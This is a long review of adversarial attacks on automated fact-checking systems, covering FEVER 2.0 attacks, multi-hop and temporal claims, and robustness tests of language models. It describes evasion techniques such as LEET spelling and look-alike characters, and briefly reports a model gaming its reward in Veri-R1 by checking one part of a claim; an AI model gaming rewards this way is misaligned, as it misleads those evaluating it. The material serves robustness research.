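Every claim appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. A phrase such as "did not" is therefore equally common in SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, and a model that uses only the claim cannot exceed 50% accuracy. Two annotators labelled 285 of the pairs, and their labels matched the intended ones in 94% of cases.

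All three models tested did much worse on the new pairs. UNC's inference model fell from 81.8% on ordinary SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims to 58.7%, ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%, and BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%. UNC's fall is striking because the team built the new pairs from original pairs that this model had judged correctly.

Reducing the influence of the phrases did not fully restore accuracy, so they explain only part of these falls. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight in training to claims in which a phrase appeared with an unexpected label, such as true claims containing "did not". With these weights, the share of "did not" claims labelled REFUTED fell from 83% to 35%, close to an even split among three labels. Accuracy on the new pairs rose by only 3.4 points for ESIM and 3.3 for BERT, and accuracy on ordinary claims fell by 4.8 points for ESIM and 1.6 for BERT.

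Some of the remaining errors may come from the design of the test. Much of the invented evidence contradicts the real world. One passage says Aristotle never visited Athens, and a model trained on text that says otherwise may give the wrong label for reasons unrelated to phrasing. Schuster and colleagues want a fact-checker to follow the evidence regardless, because facts change. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon was true until she won it in July 2019. In other cases, the labels conflict with FEVER's conventions. In one set of four, the evidence calls the actor Tim Roth English in one version and American in the other, and the mismatched pairs are labeled REFUTED. Under the guideline that made "Shakira is Canadian" NOT ENOUGH INFO, these pairs should arguably have that label too.

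### Claim-only guessing on newer datasets

Newer datasets have the same problem to different degrees. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on the words of the claims in four datasets, without evidence. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, however rare. The classifier beat random guessing by 6.5 points on SciFact, which contains expert-written claims about biomedical research, and 26.7 on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

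On ClimateCheck, the classifier scored 59.5, while two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest scored 31.5 and 28.7 using evidence they retrieved themselves. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on ClimateCheck claims, whereas the two systems came from a contest on a different dataset. A developer who looked only at the ranking could easily mistake familiarity with the dataset for skill at checking facts.

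The team also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples. On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checking websites had investigated, it classified 51 of 63 claims correctly with no evidence. It classified 55 correctly with gold evidence and 24 with passages found by a keyword search, perhaps partly because NOT ENOUGH INFO is a reasonable answer when the passages are irrelevant. On ClimateCheck, it classified 38 of 55 claims correctly with no evidence and 39 with gold evidence.

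Phrases like "did not" probably don't explain these results, because the researchers had not trained the model on either dataset's labels. The model had probably memorised many of the facts already, and its training data may have included some of the AVeriTeC claims. Rules that preserve a claim's meaning are a poor test of such a model, since it can match the reworded claim to a memorised fact and answer from that. A symmetric test would be more informative, because it uses invented evidence that makes the memorised answer wrong.

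### Seventeen changes for language models

*FactEval* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) extended the rule-based method to language models. It applied 17 hand-designed changes to 9,999 FEVER claims (16 according to the abstract, but the list of examples has 17). Some change words, for example by contracting "did not" to "didn't", writing numbers as words, or appending "and true is true" three times. Others change characters. One replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and another, called LEET after a style of online spelling, replaces them with digits and symbols, as in "5candal is a M3xican band."

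The models received the evidence directly, so the experiment tested only the inference step. Three were small open language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Mamta and Cocarascu prompted them with instructions alone, with six solved examples, and, for Mistral and Gemma, with a request to think step by step. For comparison, they trained BERT on FEVER. The table gives label accuracy in per cent, with the LEET and look-alike changes at the stronger of the two settings tested.

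| Model | Unaltered | Contractions | Swapped letters | Look-alikes | Jumbled word order | LEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions only | 57.43 | 47.55 | 39.05 | 47.53 | 35.71 | 37.45 |
| Mistral, instructions only | 72.73 | 70.32 | 65.68 | 62.58 | 60.33 | 46.58 |
| Gemma, instructions only | 77.44 | 75.74 | 70.42 | 66.66 | 65.04 | 50.89 |
| Mistral, six examples | 83.82 | 81.87 | 74.63 | 69.65 | 59.85 | 42.98 |
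| BERT | 94.01 | 81.36 | 71.94 | 70.87 | 73.15 | 48.65 |

LEET spelling did the most damage to every model here except Llama, for which jumbled word order was slightly worse. Solved examples made Mistral better at ordinary claims but no more resistant to LEET, which lowered its accuracy by 41 points. Asking it to think step by step did not help either, as LEET still lowered its accuracy from 81.11% to 42.70%. Milder rewording had little effect on the better models. When prompts contained only instructions, contractions, numbers written as words and synonyms for adjectives each lowered Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy by between 1.7 and 3.2 points.

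Mild changes probably hurt BERT less than its scores suggest. Its accuracy was 81.36% after introducing contractions, 81.82% after expanding them and 81.58% after writing numbers as words. These changes affect different claims and leave many unchanged, so the similar scores suggest a common cause. For instance, the altered sets may differ from the original in formatting or in which claims they include. Even compared with this level of about 81%, LEET lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 30 points.

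For most models, the paper's attack success rates equal the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, but some of the rates for Gemma with six examples do not. Contractions lowered its accuracy from 61.25% to 49.54%, a relative fall of 19.1%, but the paper reports a rate of 7.11%. Mamta and Cocarascu call Gemma the most robust of the three models in this setting, although the accuracies show it was the least robust to contractions.

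Like the 2019 rules, these changes sometimes go wrong. One of the paper's examples begins with the true claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. Swapping neighbouring characters changed the year to 1979, but the label stayed SUPPORTED. Llama and Gemma then answered REFUTED, which was correct for the altered claim but counted as an error. Jumbling the words can also reverse who did what to whom. Thorne and colleagues had avoided spelling changes because FEVER's guidelines count a claim with typographical errors as incorrect. Under the rules of FEVER 2.0, FactEval's most damaging changes would therefore have had a very low correctness rate.

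Misspellings still matter because people post misspelled claims, and may do so deliberately to evade a filter. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that realistic typing errors lowered the performance of 18 open models on a range of tasks, and that neither a larger model nor more examples reliably prevented the drop.

Complete fact-checking systems seem more robust than FactEval's models. Ou and colleagues applied four of FactEval's changes (LEET, look-alikes, swapped letters and phonetic spelling) to three systems that combine a language model with web search. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points, and valid attacks succeeded on 4.3% to 12.1% of claims. DEFAME, the most accurate of the three on unaltered claims, dropped from 78.7% to 70.6% under LEET. The experiment used different claims from FactEval and only two labels, so it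 doesn't establish how much of the improvement is real.

Neither study repeats the main test from 2019, because neither negates claims or rewrites them in a new grammatical form. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) comes closer. It applies typos, automatic negation and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* to true and false statements, and concludes that language models' internal representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to training text. However, it tests models' knowledge, and a model with unreliable knowledge might still judge a reworded claim correctly when given the evidence.

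## Why do claims that combine several facts cause errors?

Rewriting rules change a claim's wording but not the evidence it needs. In its largest group of attacks, the Columbia team added a second fact to an ordinary FEVER claim, so that systems had to find and weigh more evidence. Researchers call the resulting claim multi-hop if a system can check it only by combining evidence from several sentences or pages.

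### The page that the claim does not name

A search starts from the words in a claim, but a multi-hop claim may describe a person or thing without naming it. One claim in *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of multi-hop claims, is that the 1997 Rookie of the Year in CART, an American motor-racing series, races a Ford Fusion in NASCAR, a stock-car series. The evidence is on Patrick Carpentier's page, but his name isn't in the claim. A system has to find the page on the 1997 CART season, get his name from it, and then search for that name. If it searches only once, it has little to search with except "Ford Fusion" and "NASCAR", which fit many drivers.

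This may be partly why the earlier Columbia system that Hidey and colleagues describe found complete evidence for 86% of ordinary FEVER claims that needed one sentence of evidence, but only 17% of those that needed a second. The additional sentences must have been much harder to find, because if the system had found each sentence independently 86% of the time, it would have found both for 74% of the claims that needed two.

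### Three ways to add a fact

For its conjunction attack, the Columbia team used a program to join two FEVER claims about the same subject with "and". The new claim is SUPPORTED if both parts are, REFUTED if at least one part is, and NOT ENOUGH INFO otherwise. One example is "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author." Leigh's Wikipedia page confirms that she was an author but doesn't mention New York, so the claim is NOT ENOUGH INFO. The evidence for both parts is on one page, so the example mainly tests how well a system weighs evidence. The team submitted 54 REFUTED and 75 NOT ENOUGH INFO conjunctions, but no SUPPORTED ones.

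People wrote the multi-hop claims by hand. They chose a FEVER claim whose evidence page mentioned another entity with its own page, then added a fact from that second page. For example, they added "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon" to "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film". The director, Shane Black, did write *Lethal Weapon*, but he is American. To notice the error, a system must work out who directed the film and then look him up.

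The third attack, also written by hand, adds a detail that FEVER's copy of Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, which changes the label to NOT ENOUGH INFO. For example, the team extended "Duff McKagan is an American citizen" with "born in Seattle". McKagan does come from Seattle, so a system that relies on memorized facts could accept the claim and be marked wrong. The team wrote 50 of these claims. To label them correctly, a system has to detect that its evidence covers only part of the claim.

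### Retrieval failures and inference failures

The table combines two sets of results for the eight systems in FEVER 2.0. The failure rates, from Hidey and colleagues, are raw potencies for each label. The last three columns, from Thorne and colleagues, cover only the valid claims in the hidden half of the submission.

| Attack | Failures on SUPPORTED (%) | Failures on REFUTED (%) | Failures on NOT ENOUGH INFO (%) | Valid hidden claims | FEVER score (%) | Label accuracy (%) |
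|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | – | 55 | 63 | 50 | 38.25 | 42.50 |
| Multi-hop | 88 | 93 | 50 | 130 | 31.54 | 51.64 |
| Unverifiable detail | – | – | 50 | 20 | 55.63 | 55.63 |

The systems almost always failed on multi-hop claims that required evidence. They did much better on those labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO, where the rules require no evidence. The failure rates and the number of claims with each label imply that nearly three quarters of the successful answers to multi-hop claims were NOT ENOUGH INFO. The overall FEVER score of 31.54% therefore overstates how well the systems combined facts.

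The gap between label accuracy and FEVER score suggests which step failed. For multi-hop claims the gap is 20 points, so the systems chose the right label without returning complete evidence in about a fifth of their answers. For conjunctions it is only four points, and most of the errors were wrong labels.

Results for the Columbia team's own contest system separate retrieval errors from labeling errors more clearly. Hidey and colleagues tested it on the released half of their claims, and their percentages correspond to 86 multi-hop claims with gold evidence. The system found complete evidence for 25 of them and chose the right label for 48, but did both for only 17. Retrieval therefore failed on 61 claims, and the system mislabeled eight of the 25 for which it had complete evidence. The 31 correct labels it gave without complete evidence must have come from partial evidence or guessing.

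On conjunctions, the same system failed mostly at inference. It found complete evidence for 23 of the 25 claims that needed any, but labelled only 10 of all 59 conjunctions correctly, so it must have mislabelled at least 13 claims despite having complete evidence. It also made inference errors on unverifiable details. For instance, it mislabelled "Taran Killam is a stage actor" although it had retrieved the right evidence.

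*CREDENCE* (2026) offers a likely explanation. An inference model that judges a compound claim in one pass may accept it because strong evidence for most of its parts outweighs a contradiction in one. The same could happen when one part has no evidence.

### HoVer and EX-FEVER

Later datasets let researchers study the problem on far more claims. Jiang and colleagues built *HoVer*'s 26,171 claims from questions that require two Wikipedia pages to answer. Writers turned each question and its answer into a claim, then lengthened some claims by replacing a name, such as Carpentier's, with a description from a third page, and sometimes a fourth. Other claims were altered so that the evidence no longer supported them.

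The first two rows of results below show how often a keyword search returned every page needed for a SUPPORTED claim. The last row shows the label accuracy of a BERT model that received all the evidence.

| | Two pages needed | Three pages needed | Four pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages among the top 5 (%) | 42.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| All pages among the top 100 (%) | 80.0 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
| Label accuracy with all evidence (%) | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 |

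Retrieval got much worse as claims required evidence from more pages, while inference hardly changed. Inference may have held steady partly because of cues in the wording, since a model trained on *HoVer* labeled 63.7% of the claims correctly without seeing any evidence. The best complete system both chose the right label and returned a supporting sentence from every necessary page for only 14.9% of claims. People managed 81% on a sample of 100.

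*HoVer* also showed that such claims are hard to label. One example is "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director." A page may show that a Bale film from 2010 had an English director, but he could have made another film that year with an American. Annotators struggled to tell REFUTED from NOT ENOUGH INFO, so a second annotator agreed with only 63% of the labels in a sample. When Jiang and colleagues merged the two labels, agreement rose to 90%. The claim about *The Nice Guys* has a similar problem. Under FEVER's guideline about Shakira, Wikipedia's description of Shane Black as American would not prove that he isn't also Danish, even though REFUTED seems the natural label.

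*EX-FEVER* (2023) went back to three labels. It contains more than 60,000 claims that need two or three pages, each with a written explanation of how the evidence leads to the label. It compared a search model that scored each page separately against the claim with one that used the pages it had already found to look for the next. The second model found exactly the right set of pages for 43.3% of claims, compared with 32.4% for the first. A BERT model chose the right label for 73.3% of claims when using the second model's results and 67.7% when using the first's.

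### Searching more than once

Current language models can carry out this stepwise search themselves. In *MERMAID* (2026), a model reasons about what information is still missing, searches for it, reads the results and repeats these steps until it reaches a verdict or a fixed limit. For the claim about the racing driver, such a system can look up the 1997 season, find Carpentier's name and use it in the next search.

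A language model may also fill in the missing name from memory. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes an automatically improved prompt for writing follow-up searches on difficult *HoVer* claims. If a claim mentions "the drummer" without a name, the prompt tells the model to infer who this probably is and include that person's page in the search. This can save a step, but a wrong guess will send the search to the wrong person.

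In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested models that could search up to three times before answering. They also trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different searches and answers and gets rewards for good ones. The table compares their results on FEVER, where most claims need one page, and *EX-FEVER*. "With evidence" is a measure much like the FEVER score.

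| Model | FEVER: label (%) | FEVER: with evidence (%) | EX-FEVER: label (%) | EX-FEVER: with evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.33 | 60.44 | 54.75 | 26.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 62.78 | 47.22 | 42.71 | 19.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 69.56 | 55.89 | 61.09 | 32.45 |

GPT-4o scores low on *EX-FEVER* largely because it has to find the evidence. Before the experiments, He and colleagues kept only claims that GPT-4o answered perfectly when it was given the evidence. When it had to search for the evidence, it chose the right label for little more than half of the multi-hop claims.

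The errors also resemble those of the 2019 systems. On a stricter measure that allows no superfluous evidence, GPT-4o succeeded on 16.7% of SUPPORTED claims in *EX-FEVER*, 13.3% of REFUTED claims and 44.1% of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. On Columbia's multi-hop claims, the FEVER 2.0 systems had corresponding success rates of 12%, 7% and 50%. The claims and measures differ, but GPT-4o and the FEVER 2.0 systems both did best on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which don't require them to assemble a chain of evidence.

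Training raised the small model's performance above GPT-4o's on *EX-FEVER*, although the small model had trained on other claims from that dataset. He et al. had noticed that a model could earn a reward by checking one part of a claim and answering SUPPORTED. They therefore gave full credit for the label only if the model cited all the gold evidence, and half credit if it cited more than half of it.

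GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much better search systems now exist. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (November 2026) reports that a new system had an average recall of 79.3% on three sets of multi-hop questions, compared with 62.9% for an earlier method using the same language model. The new system's recall on two sets of simpler factual questions was 79.2% and 82.0%, so needing several steps no longer lowered recall much. However, the experiment used questions rather than claims, and mainly measured whether the system found documents containing the answer. A fact-checker must also find the documents that connect the claim to that answer, so it may do worse.

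### Splitting a claim into parts

Another common approach is claim decomposition, in which a language model splits a claim into smaller ones and checks each separately. This should help with conjunctions, because strong evidence for one part can no longer hide a contradiction in another. *CREDENCE* combines the results by the rule the Columbia team used to label its conjunctions: the whole claim is REFUTED if any part is refuted, and otherwise NOT ENOUGH INFO if any part is unsettled.

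Multi-hop claims are harder to divide because their parts depend on each other. A system cannot check whether "the director" is Danish until it has identified the director. *BiDeV* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to identify unnamed people and things before checking the claim. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does the same, but also has the model review each step against the original claim.

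Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on claims with only two possible labels. All the methods used the small model GPT-4o-mini and received the gold evidence, so retrieval could not have caused the errors. HiSS and Factcheck-GPT split claims but lack the additional checks in *ReflectFact*. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Method | HoVer, two pages | HoVer, three pages | HoVer, four pages | EX-FEVER, two pages | EX-FEVER, three pages |
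|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 | 80.10 | 72.11 |
| HiSS | 75.45 | 65.10 | 66.02 | 82.28 | 74.91 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 75.33 | 67.84 | 67.31 | 82.81 | 75.10 |
| BiDeV | 80.08 | 74.57 | 69.95 | 83.48 | 76.38 |
| ReflectFact | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 | 86.68 | 80.55 |

GPT-4o-mini did worse on claims that combined facts from more pages even when it was given all the evidence, so better retrieval would not remove every error. Splitting claims into parts was not reliably helpful on its own. Compared with checking the whole claim at once, HiSS and Factcheck-GPT did better on *EX-FEVER* but worse throughout *HoVer*. *ReflectFact* scored highest in every test, but its score still fell by almost ten points between two-page and four-page claims.

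In one of the paper's examples, a claim refers to "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". The system correctly identifies the film as *War Dogs* and replaces the whole description with the title. But *War Dogs* came out in 2016, so the replacement removes the false date from the claim before the system has checked it. The verdict can then be wrong even if every later step is correct. When Zhao and colleagues removed the review of each reasoning step, *ReflectFact*'s score on four-page claims fell from 73.74 to 69.98.

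Language models can often split text into separate claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 small claims a model had extracted from longer answers. Only one claim misrepresented the original, although another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But those answers were not written as multi-hop puzzles, which require combining several facts. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) argues that splitting mistakes are especially likely to spread through multi-hop claims, because systems focus on isolated parts and lose the connections between them.

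Each part also needs suitable evidence, as Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They divided 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked the passages that settled it. The language model Qwen3-14B scored 56.4 in macro-F1 when it judged whole claims as true or false. It scored 62.7 when it also received the parts, each with its correct label and marked passages. When all the evidence was repeated after every part instead, it scored 58.7, and the gain over 56.4 was too small to rule out chance.

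The model got its best result when it was given the labels of the parts, which reveal much of the answer and wouldn't be available to a working fact-checker. With the matched passages but no labels, the model scored 54.9, slightly below its result for whole claims. In the most realistic version, it had to label the parts itself using the repeated evidence, and its score on a smaller test set fell to 43.4. Some of its labels were wrong, and those errors carried over into the final verdict.

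These conditions may help explain why studies of splitting disagree, an inconsistency that Hu, Long and Wang (2024) describe in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model. Newer search agents still make related mistakes. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) lists badly chosen searches and incorrect division into steps as separate types of error, so an agent can fail on a multi-hop claim by planning the wrong steps, even if it searches well at each one.

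## Why do dates and the order of events cause errors?

Evidence can settle a claim about time even if it contains none of the dates in the claim. Wikipedia may give the year of an event, while the claim says the event happened four years before another year, or before another event. The system then has to calculate the year or compare the dates. The Columbia team devoted 313 of its 1,000 claims to this kind of reasoning. A program rewrote the dates in 258 of them, and people wrote the other 55.

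### Rewriting a date

The program took FEVER claims containing "in" followed by a date and made seven new versions of each. The table shows four of these rewrites for the true claim "Wikipedia began in 2001", where y is the year Wikipedia began. The false versions are illustrations.

| Rewrite of "in 2001" | Condition for truth | A false version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before 2005 | y = 2005 − 4 | 4 years before 2007 |
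| between 1999 and 2003 | 1999 ≤ y ≤ 2003 | between 2004 and 2008 |
| before 2008 | y < 2008 | before 2000 |
| in the first decade of the 21st century | 2001 ≤ y ≤ 2010 | in the last decade of the 20th century |

The arithmetic version is true in exactly the same cases as the original, so it always keeps the original label. The other versions are less specific, so they can turn a false claim into a true one. For example, "Wikipedia began in 2003" is false, but "Wikipedia began before 2008" is true. The new claim stays false only if its date range excludes the real date. One of the team's examples starts from the false claim that Lady Gaga's album *Artpop* was a number-one record in 2009. The program changed "in 2009" to "before 2010", and the claim stayed false because Gaga only began planning the album in 2011.

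A system that matches words can check the original claim about Wikipedia by finding "2001" in the evidence. The arithmetic version replaces that year with 2005, which the evidence may not mention. The *Artpop* claim also requires reasoning, since the evidence gives the year planning began and the system has to infer that the album can't have topped the charts before then.

### Comparing two events

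The hand-written claims relate one event to another, usually without giving a date. One is that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". To check it, a system must:

1. identify the territory and find that its first governor was William Henry Harrison;
2. find that Indiana became a state in 1816 and that Harrison died in 1841;
3. interpret "lived long enough to see" as meaning that he was still alive when Indiana became a state;
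4. compare the two years and conclude that the claim is SUPPORTED.

The team found material for these claims by searching Wikipedia for sentences that call someone "the A of Y", where A is a role such as "first governor" and Y links to another page. People then compared the dates on the two pages and wrote a claim about how the events were related.

Some claims about the order of events can be judged without comparing dates. One example is "Lisa Murkowski's father resigned from the Senate after serving as Senator." Nobody can resign from the Senate without having served in it, so a system could choose SUPPORTED. It would still score zero if it failed to return the recorded evidence, which comes from two pages.

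### Results in FEVER 2.0

Hidey and colleagues report how often the eight systems failed on claims with each label.

| Attack | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rewriting | 59% of 49 claims | 80% of 129 claims | 46% of 80 claims |
| Multi-hop temporal | 98% of 46 claims | 98% of 5 claims | 29% of 4 claims |

Thorne and colleagues accepted 94 date claims as valid in the hidden half of the submission. On these claims, the systems' average FEVER score was 27.53%, and their average label accuracy was 34.18%, about what random guessing would achieve. On the 24 valid multi-hop temporal claims, the average FEVER score was 8.33% and label accuracy was 24.48%.

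The two attacks seem to have caused errors at different steps. Results for the Columbia team's contest system on the released half of the claims correspond to 142 date claims, 98 of which needed evidence. The system found complete evidence for 78 of these, but mislabelled at least 39 of the 78. So rewriting the date mostly left retrieval intact and caused errors at the inference step, where the system judges the claim against the evidence.

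On the multi-hop temporal claims, the same system found complete evidence for only three of the 29 that needed any. It labelled one of the 30 claims correctly and scored zero. The system seldom had the dates to reason about, so these results only weakly support Liu and colleagues, who cite this attack as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics rather than deep reasoning. A better example of failed reasoning comes from the team's repaired system. It found the right pages for a claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was born before the tournament was first held. The player, Bobby Orr, was born in 1948, but the system failed to work out that this was before 1976.

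The samples are too small for precise conclusions. If the valid claims were a random sample of their kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 37% for the date score and from about 2% to 26% for the temporal score. The uncertainty in the date score is probably greater than this range, because the program made seven versions of each original. The 258 date claims could have come from as few as 37 originals, and a system that misunderstood one original might fail on all its versions.

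Only five temporal claims were labelled REFUTED and four NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is too few to draw general conclusions from. The comparison between SUPPORTED claims is more reliable, since the two groups had 49 and 46 claims and a gap between 59% and 98% is unlikely to be due to chance. Claims that related two events were clearly harder than claims with a rewritten date, though much of the extra difficulty came from finding the evidence.

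### Dates and order in language models

Language models can also get a fact wrong when its date is expressed differently. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked six models 3,000 questions drawn from a newspaper archive, then replaced years such as "2019" with phrases such as "5 years ago". The models got between 28% and 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong after the change. GPT-4 answered 43.3% of the original questions correctly, but 30.5% correctly in both forms. All the models could work out what year it had been five years earlier when asked only that, so the subtraction itself was not the obstacle.

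A likelier explanation is that models often answer from the topic and make little use of the year. Asked who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, the small model Mistral 7B correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but it gave the same answer for 1995, 2010 and 1970. When Wallat and colleagues deleted the year from their questions, the six models still correctly answered more than half of the questions they had got right before. Some of those questions may have only one possible answer whatever the year, so this result may overstate how often the models ignored it. The questions also tested memory, and a fact-checker given a text that contains the date may do better.

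In *ChronoFact*, Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024) checked claims about the order of events against evidence. They built the ChronoClaims dataset from dated facts in Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia. A language model turned three to five facts about the same person or thing into a claim, and the team made false claims by rearranging the events. Many claims contain no dates and indicate the order only with words such as "then" and "thereafter".

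GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of 61.9 on these claims, where guessing between the two labels would score about 50. Its score fell from 70.1 on claims with three events to 55.5 on claims with five. ChronoFact, the team's own system, orders the events from the claim and the evidence chronologically and compares the two sequences. It scored 85.5 overall and lost less than two points between three events and five. However, it had trained on about 40,000 claims of the same kind, while GPT-4o had received no examples. On T-FEVER, a set of claims with time expressions from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, ChronoFact led by only 56.3 to 53.8. Most of those claims contain a single event, so there is little order to check.

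Splitting a claim into parts can help with conjunctions but may make errors about order more likely. For example, one claim was that the Israeli academic Yossi Yona became a professor before joining a political party. TACV, an earlier system by the group that built ChronoFact, checked each event separately, found evidence for all of them and accepted the claim. ChronoFact placed the party membership first and so rejected the claim. But the evidence doesn't clearly support that order, because it dates the membership only to when Yona was "at university", which could mean as a student or as a member of staff.

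Events can also overlap or recur. The footballer Davie Dodds was at Dundee United from 1975 to 1986 and at Arbroath from 1977 to 1978. TACV rejected the true claim that Dodds was at Dundee United before joining Arbroath, apparently because it treated joining one club as leaving the other. In a sample of 50 ChronoFact errors, 82% came from claims without explicit dates.

Newer models are much better at the basic operations. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether models could order events they already knew about. GPT-5 made no mistakes on lists of any length at medium or high reasoning effort, but did worse on longer lists at lower settings. In Aarnes and Setty (2026), *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, GPT-5.4 Pro correctly rejected 93.4% of claims in which a false range replaced an exact number. That experiment covered all kinds of numbers,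 not just dates, and gave the model the gold evidence, but it suggests that a rewrite such as "between 1999 and 2003" would now fool a leading model much less often.

Models may score well on tests of reasoning about time in large part because the material is familiar. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) examined the common assumption that calculating dates and understanding how events relate are separate skills. They found little evidence that existing tests measure either one as a coherent ability that carries over between tasks. Knowledge mattered more, and models scored well largely by remembering how time typically works. A model could do well on ordinary sequences, such as studying before becoming a professor, and still fail when someone's life followed an unusual order.

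### Claims whose truth changes

All the claims discussed so far have a fixed answer. Wikipedia will always have begun four years before 2005. Other claims need no arithmetic but are true only at certain times. For example, whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app depends on when someone asks. FEVER avoids this problem by using one fixed copy of Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues later built the VitaminC dataset because Wikipedia's evidence changes. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains that VitaminC pairs similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it.

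Someone trying to mislead a current fact-checker could repeat a claim that used to be true. The system might accept it because of old information in the model's memory, or because a search returns an old page.

Relying on memory is a clear weakness when events are newer than a model's training data. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o was 70.07% accurate on claims from before its knowledge cutoff and 48.74% accurate on later ones. The two sets contain different claims, so the later ones may also have been harder for other reasons. Supplying the date does not always help. *CANDY* (2025), a test of Chinese fact-checking, describes cases in which a model relied on information it had seen often instead of the date the user gave.

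Web search improves accuracy, but the model then has to choose between old and new pages. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. The two leading models often found the necessary evidence but were misled by other pages, and retrieval was no longer their main source of error.

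To find out which pages caused the errors, Hu and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents. Its accuracy was 70.8% with only the correct evidence and 64.6% with outdated pages added, or nine fewer correct answers out of 144. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the added pages also included some that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. Many of these pages were newer than the correct evidence, so a model that simply relied on the newest page would answer incorrectly.

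The model relied partly on publication dates. When the researchers swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. The model was answering questions rather than labeling claims, but a fact-checker also has to choose between correct and outdated pages before it can reach a verdict.

Telling a fact-checker which date to judge claims by has had little effect. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so annotators labelled each claim as of a recorded date. Six models then judged the claims with and without being told that date.

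The date changed macro-F1 by at most 6.3 points out of 100, and did not always improve it. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small Japanese model, which rose from 45.8 to 52.1 when it had to choose among several pages. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.1 rose only from 70.0 to 70.5 and Sonnet 5 from 70.5 to 70.7, differences too small to rule out chance. The test's design may partly explain these results. The recorded date was the day the researchers collected the evidence, so the pages usually reflected the right period already, and many of the claims concerned facts that do not change. The instruction would matter more in a test that asked about an earlier date and included later pages in the collection.

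Changing facts also make the tests unreliable. Of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found in their source datasets, 76% were wrong because the answer had changed since annotation, and 10% because the cited page no longer supported it. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) looks for outdated answers by searching the web for current ones and comparing them with a test's reference answers. Without such a check, a fact-checker that finds the latest information can score lower than one that repeats an old answer.

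## Why do numbers, comparisons and counting cause errors?

Fact-checkers may also have to compare numbers other than dates. The Massachusetts team based nearly half its submission on claims about the sizes of places. Checking these claims only requires deciding which of two numbers is larger, but all eight systems in FEVER 2.0 scored zero on them.

### Nerva and Madhya Pradesh

The team called the attack SubsetNum. Its template relies on one inference about three regions:

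if A lies inside B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C.

In the team's claim that Nerva is larger than Madhya Pradesh, A is the Spanish town, B is the province of Huelva and C is the Indian state. Three sentences from three Wikipedia pages settle it:

1. Nerva is in the province of Huelva.
2. Huelva has an area of 10,148 square kilometres.
3. Madhya Pradesh has an area of 308,252 square kilometres.

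The claim is therefore REFUTED, while a claim that Nerva is smaller would be SUPPORTED. The team submitted 50 claims with each label.

A search based on the words of the claim can find the first and third sentences, because the claim names Nerva and Madhya Pradesh. The second sentence, which gives the area of Huelva province, reads "Its area is 10,148 km²". Neither this sentence nor the claim names Huelva, and the only useful word they share is "area", which also appears in descriptions of many other places. A system therefore has to read Nerva's page, notice the province and search again. The only region containing Nerva that the claim names is Spain, which is bigger than Madhya Pradesh, so Spain's area doesn't show how Nerva's compares.

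### A score of zero

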